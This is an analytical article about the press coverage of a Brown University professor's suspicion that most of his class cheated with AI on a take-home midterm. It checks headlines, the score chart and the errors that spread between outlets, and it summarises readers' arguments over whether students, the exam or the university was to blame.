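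Pascual published both averages in El País on 28 June, and Marginal Revolution, a blog that many economists read, reprinted the article's opening that month. Gioino covered the story in Fortune on 29 June. GoLocalProv, a local news site in Providence, where Brown is, published *“Massive Cheating” in Brown University Class, Alleges Professor* around the start of July, and the conservative blog Legal Insurrection covered the story on 3 July. Serrano told Svrluga that hundreds of people contacted him after the El País article, so the story was already spreading before anyone published a chart.

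Inside Higher Ed published Whitford's article, with the chart, on Wednesday 8 July. Brendan Nyhan and Samantha Hancox-Li posted about it that day, and Aftermath embedded Hancox-Li's post, from the social network Bluesky, in an article a few hours later. *Suspecting AI cheating, Ivy League prof ordered an in-person final* (Greenhalgh, 2026), a short blog post also dated 8 July, links to an article by Nate Anderson on the technology site Ars Technica, which must therefore have been out by then.

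TechSpot followed on 9 July. A Slashdot discussion and Notebookcheck's *University professor switches to in-person exams amid AI cheating concerns* followed on 10 July. Tom's Hardware, The Decoder and FlowingData also covered the chart or Whitford's article. So did the technology site The Next Web, in *‘We cannot choose to become idiots’*, and the Israeli business site CTech, in *AI cheating scandal at Brown University exposes challenge facing higher education*.

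Serrano's op-ed in The Free Press on 12 July then shifted attention to Brown. Fox News reported on it the next day, in an article that the Maryland radio station WFMD republished as *Ivy League professor rips university for lackluster response to alleged mass AI* (2026). Stations in the iHeart radio network, including News Radio 94.3 WSC in South Carolina, carried a similar story on 14 July. The network tagged it "ai-assisted", which presumably means AI helped to write it. Svrluga's longer article for the Washington Post was out by 16 July.

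### What did the chart add?

By 8 July, El País and Fortune had already reported the two averages, the contrived proof and the students with perfect scores who left. Riley MacLeod of Aftermath wrote that cheating with AI was not news, but added, "I've never seen it summed up so neatly".

The chart did add information, by showing how the average fall of 46 points was spread across the class. Most students lost more than 30 points, as TechSpot noted. The same average could have come from half the class losing 92 points and the other half losing nothing, which would have suggested a large group of cheats and a large group of honest students. The chart also showed individual results, including those of three students who went from 100 to zero.

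Besides the chart, the new information in Whitford's article included the lowest earlier average on the final, the number of students who formally dropped the course, and the text of Serrano's offer to the class. Some of the attention probably came from these details or from the size of Inside Higher Ed's readership among academics.

Other articles reported the averages without relying on the chart. Anderson's headline in Ars Technica gave the 50 percent fall, as did eDiscovery Today's *Scores Fell 50% When College Professor Made Students Take In-Person Final*, which summarised Anderson's article for people who handle electronic evidence in lawsuits. eDiscovery Today illustrated its post with an AI-generated picture of a robot student, and Notebookcheck used an image made with ChatGPT.

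Greenhalgh, an academic who had always "resisted demonizing students", called the situation "untenable" after reading Anderson's article. Greenhalgh quoted a passage about the 27 students who left or missed the final, none of whom appear on the chart. Of those students, 22 had perfect midterm scores.

### Did the headlines match the data?

Inside Higher Ed's headline used the word "suspects", so it would be accurate even if Serrano's suspicion was wrong. GoLocalProv ("alleges"), Fox News ("alleged") and Svrluga ("suspected") were similarly careful. Inside Higher Ed's headline circulated in versions with "most of his class" and "majority of his class", and both fit Serrano's estimate that at least 50 of 86 students cheated.

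Stronger claims appeared before the chart did. Gioino's headline on 29 June said that Serrano had given take-home exams and "discovered mass cheating". It also quoted him as saying that humanity "has chosen to become idiots". In the interview, he was warning about what would follow if workers just pressed a button and let AI do their jobs, a condition the headline left out.

TechSpot wrote in its headline that the chart "exposes the scale of AI cheating in college exams". The chart shows how far scores fell in one class, but it cannot show how many of those students used AI, and it provides even less information about other colleges.

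The Next Web called the scores a professor's "proof of mass AI cheating", but wrote in its first sentence only that Serrano "suspects" it. The evidence of mass cheating is strong, but the evidence that AI was the main method is mostly the contrived proof, which the article mentions only as a "very convoluted style".

The same article ends by claiming that without AI, "half the apparent knowledge" disappears. This assumes that without AI, the students would have scored the same on the midterm as they did on the final. If midterm scores were inflated by 24 to 40 points, as the class's earlier results suggest, the inflation was 25 to 42 percent of the midterm average of 96. Some of it may have come from friends' help or unlimited time rather than AI.

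"Scores fell 50%" is nearly right arithmetically and contains no accusation. But it omits how much scores would normally fall, so readers can easily attribute the whole drop to AI. One reader commented under eDiscovery Today's post that scores "don't fall 50% unless people are cheating", but they can if the second exam is much harder. The Decoder's headline is more misleading on this point because it says Serrano made students "take the exam without AI", which implies that they took the same exam twice.

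Aftermath's headline, *How AI Is Ruining Education, In One Handy Chart*, makes the broadest claim. A single class is a poor sample of education in general, and this one had an unusual exam, was held after a shooting and enrolled nearly three times the usual maximum number of students.

### The claim that only two students were honest

Tom's Hardware said in its headline that only two students scored within 10 percent of their midterm score. The count is correct, but it sounds worse than it is, because many students would fall outside that range without cheating. If an honest class averaged 72.5 on both exams, with individual scores typically 15 points from the average and a correlation of 0.7 between the two scores, only about 47 percent of the students would score within 10 percent of their midterm score.

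Two of the 59 students fell within the range, which is very few, but it is a mistake to treat everyone outside it as guilty. TechSpot came close to doing so when it wrote that only two students "probably took the tests without AI", and Hancox-Li wrote that everyone was cheating except "maybe two people".

That would mean 57 of the 59 students on the chart cheated. Serrano's own minimum is lower, at 50 students in total. If all 22 of the missing students with perfect midterms cheated, only 28 of those on the chart must have cheated to reach that total. There may well have been more, but they can't be identified from the fall in their scores. MacLeod was less sweeping and thought some of the class had probably not cheated.

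### Errors that spread

Several articles gave 96 as the midterm average of the students who took the final. That was the average for all 86 students, and those who took the final averaged about 95. The claim probably came from Ars Technica. In *No! You're saying students cheat?*, PZ Myers quotes an article in which the average fell "from 96 all the way down to 48" among those who took the test, and eDiscovery Today's summary of Anderson's Ars Technica article uses the same words. Notebookcheck and The Next Web make the same claim in slightly different words.

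The figure of 48 is also slightly too low, though neither error changes the story much. Pascual and Gioino both used 48 in June, before Whitford gave the exact figure of 48.6, which rounds to 49. Later articles kept using 48, perhaps because it is exactly half of 96.

Pascual's mistaken figure of 89 students taking the midterm reappeared in a Slashdot discussion of Whitford's article, where one reader estimated that "85 out of 89 students cheated". Whitford's figure was 86, so the reader had probably seen the El País article or something derived from it. The estimate also covers about 30 students who have no final scores.

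Fox News, Gioino and Svrluga all said the 27 missing students had dropped the course, although 9 had stayed enrolled. Pascual, who wrote first, had correctly said only that the students did not show up for the final.

Other mistakes appeared in only one or two places:

- TechSpot credited Whitford's chart to Serrano.
- TechSpot and Tom's Hardware gave 30 as the usual enrolment. It was the previous maximum, so the class grew by more than their readers would think.
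- Notebookcheck presented a paragraph about the course's enrolment as Serrano's own justification for the in-person final. Pascual wrote it, and it refers to Serrano in the third person.
- TechSpot, Notebookcheck and CTech called him Robert instead of Roberto, and CTech counted nine Ivy League universities instead of eight.

Pascual also called the case the biggest known scandal in the Ivy League. As a claim about cheating in general, this is wrong, because Harvard investigated about 125 students in 2012 over a take-home final in a government course. Gioino narrowed the claim to cheating with AI, which is more plausible, though universities rarely publish the numbers needed to check it.

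### Which outlets gave context?

The averages are easier to interpret when readers know how earlier classes did and how many students left. The table shows which articles reported this information and what evidence they included from outside the course.

| Article | Earlier midterm averages | Earlier final averages | Students who left | Wider evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascual | No | No | Yes | Princeton's new exam rules |
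| Gioino | Yes | Record low, no figure | Yes | Surveys of students |
| Aftermath | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| TechSpot | Yes | Yes | Yes | A study of AI detectors |
| Tom's Hardware | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| The Next Web | Yes | No | Yes | A survey at Princeton |
| The Decoder | Yes | Record low, no figure | Yes | Two large studies of grades |
| FlowingData | No | No | No | None |
| Svrluga | Yes | No | Yes | A survey of teenagers |

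TechSpot and Aftermath ran two of the boldest headlines. Their articles gave more of the course's history than the Washington Post did, but only in the body text.

Media reports left out the results of earlier finals more often than any other information. Without them, a reader cannot tell that the 2026 average of 48.6 was at least 16 points below any previous average, and may assume that the final was normal and only the midterm was strange.

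The cheating surveys cited in the coverage are of limited use for interpreting the chart. Gioino cites one in which 47 percent of Harvard seniors admitted to cheating, and The Next Web cites one in which 29.9 percent of Princeton students did. The Princeton figure covers anyone who had cheated on at least one exam or assignment, so it is a poor guide to how many would cheat on a particular midterm. Svrluga cites a Pew Research Center finding that 59 percent of teenagers think students at their school regularly use AI to cheat, which measures beliefs about classmates rather than actual cheating.

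The two studies cited in The Decoder are more relevant because they track grades before and after students had access to AI, but the article overstates how closely their results match Serrano's.

### Students 1 and 22

Readers could see individual students in the chart, unlike in the averages, and soon found two to root for. Student 1 scored 95.5 and 95, and Student 22 scored 55 and 59. FlowingData told students that they needed to learn to think deeply, "unless you're student number one". MacLeod joked that anyone determined to cheat should have sat next to Student 1 and copied the old-fashioned way, which would also have been better for the environment.

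Student 22 was even more popular, despite the lowest midterm score on the chart. MacLeod, who had barely passed a few graduate classes, recognised the work of a real person and wrote, "Keep on trying, buddy." The Slashdot reader who suspected 85 students of cheating gave Student 22 "props", as Nyhan had.

The praise for Student 22 is probably deserved, since someone who copied ChatGPT's answers would be unlikely to score 55 when 40 classmates scored 100. Student 1's scores also fit an honest student, but they fit a very good student who used ChatGPT to check a few proofs as well. The scores are not fully anonymous, because Student 22 will have recognised that row, and so could any friend who knew either score.

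### Who was to blame?

Many readers blamed the students. MacLeod told them to "have some self-respect", and a commenter at Tom's Hardware called them "cheating idiots". On Slashdot, one reader doubted that people could get into Brown without really wanting to learn. Another, who had taught there as a graduate student a couple of decades earlier, replied that the undergraduates' motivation was "shockingly low even then".

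Others blamed the exam. In his post, Nyhan urged fellow teachers to stop giving exams "not adapted to the current AI landscape". One Tom's Hardware reader wanted only supervised tests on paper. Another pointed out that take-home tests were easy to cheat on before AI, and wanted most graded work done in class. A Slashdot reader was harsher, saying that any exam students could cheat on was the professor's fault. That is unfair to Serrano, who made his questions harder than usual, though they were evidently not hard for ChatGPT.

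Myers and the biologist Jerry Coyne, who writes Why Evolution Is True, argued about whether a bad exam excuses students who cheat on it. Myers's own students scored higher when his exams went online, and he wrote that he "couldn't blame them for taking advantage of the system". Coyne replied that this amounts to telling students they may cheat if they can get away with it. Myers, however, gives his exams in class. He lets students cheat freely only on weekly online quizzes, which count for less than 10 percent of the grade, because working through them together is good practice.

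A teacher can be partly to blame for giving an exam that makes cheating tempting, but the cheating is still wrong. Serrano seems to hold a similar view, since he has stopped giving take-home exams but still wants Brown to impose consequences.

Brown became the main target of criticism after Serrano's op-ed appeared. The Fox News and iHeart headlines focused on the university's response, and Legal Insurrection had already highlighted Serrano's remark that the response disappointed him more than the cheating. He told Pascual that Brown gives students the benefit of the doubt partly because many come from wealthy families that donate to it. He said he had seen this before, but the article gives no examples. A Slashdot reader argued more broadly that universities treat students as paying customers and that many students only want the diploma. Neither claim can be tested with the exam scores.

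A smaller group questioned the ban on AI itself. Some of Coyne's readers compared chatbots to calculators, and one recalled having to use a slide rule in a chemistry course in 1974, a semester before calculators were allowed. But a calculator does one step of a solution the student has planned, while ChatGPT can write the whole proof. Another reader asked how having AI do an exam differs from having another person do it, and the only answer was that AI is easier to access.

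The comparison works better for other kinds of assignment. The Tom's Hardware reader who wanted most graded work done in class would let students use AI on harder projects if they then answered questions in person. One of Coyne's readers wanted to ban students from using AI from high school through college, partly so that those who would rather avoid it wouldn't have to compete with those who use it. Another replied that a ban was a "non-starter" because many jobs now require people to work with AI.
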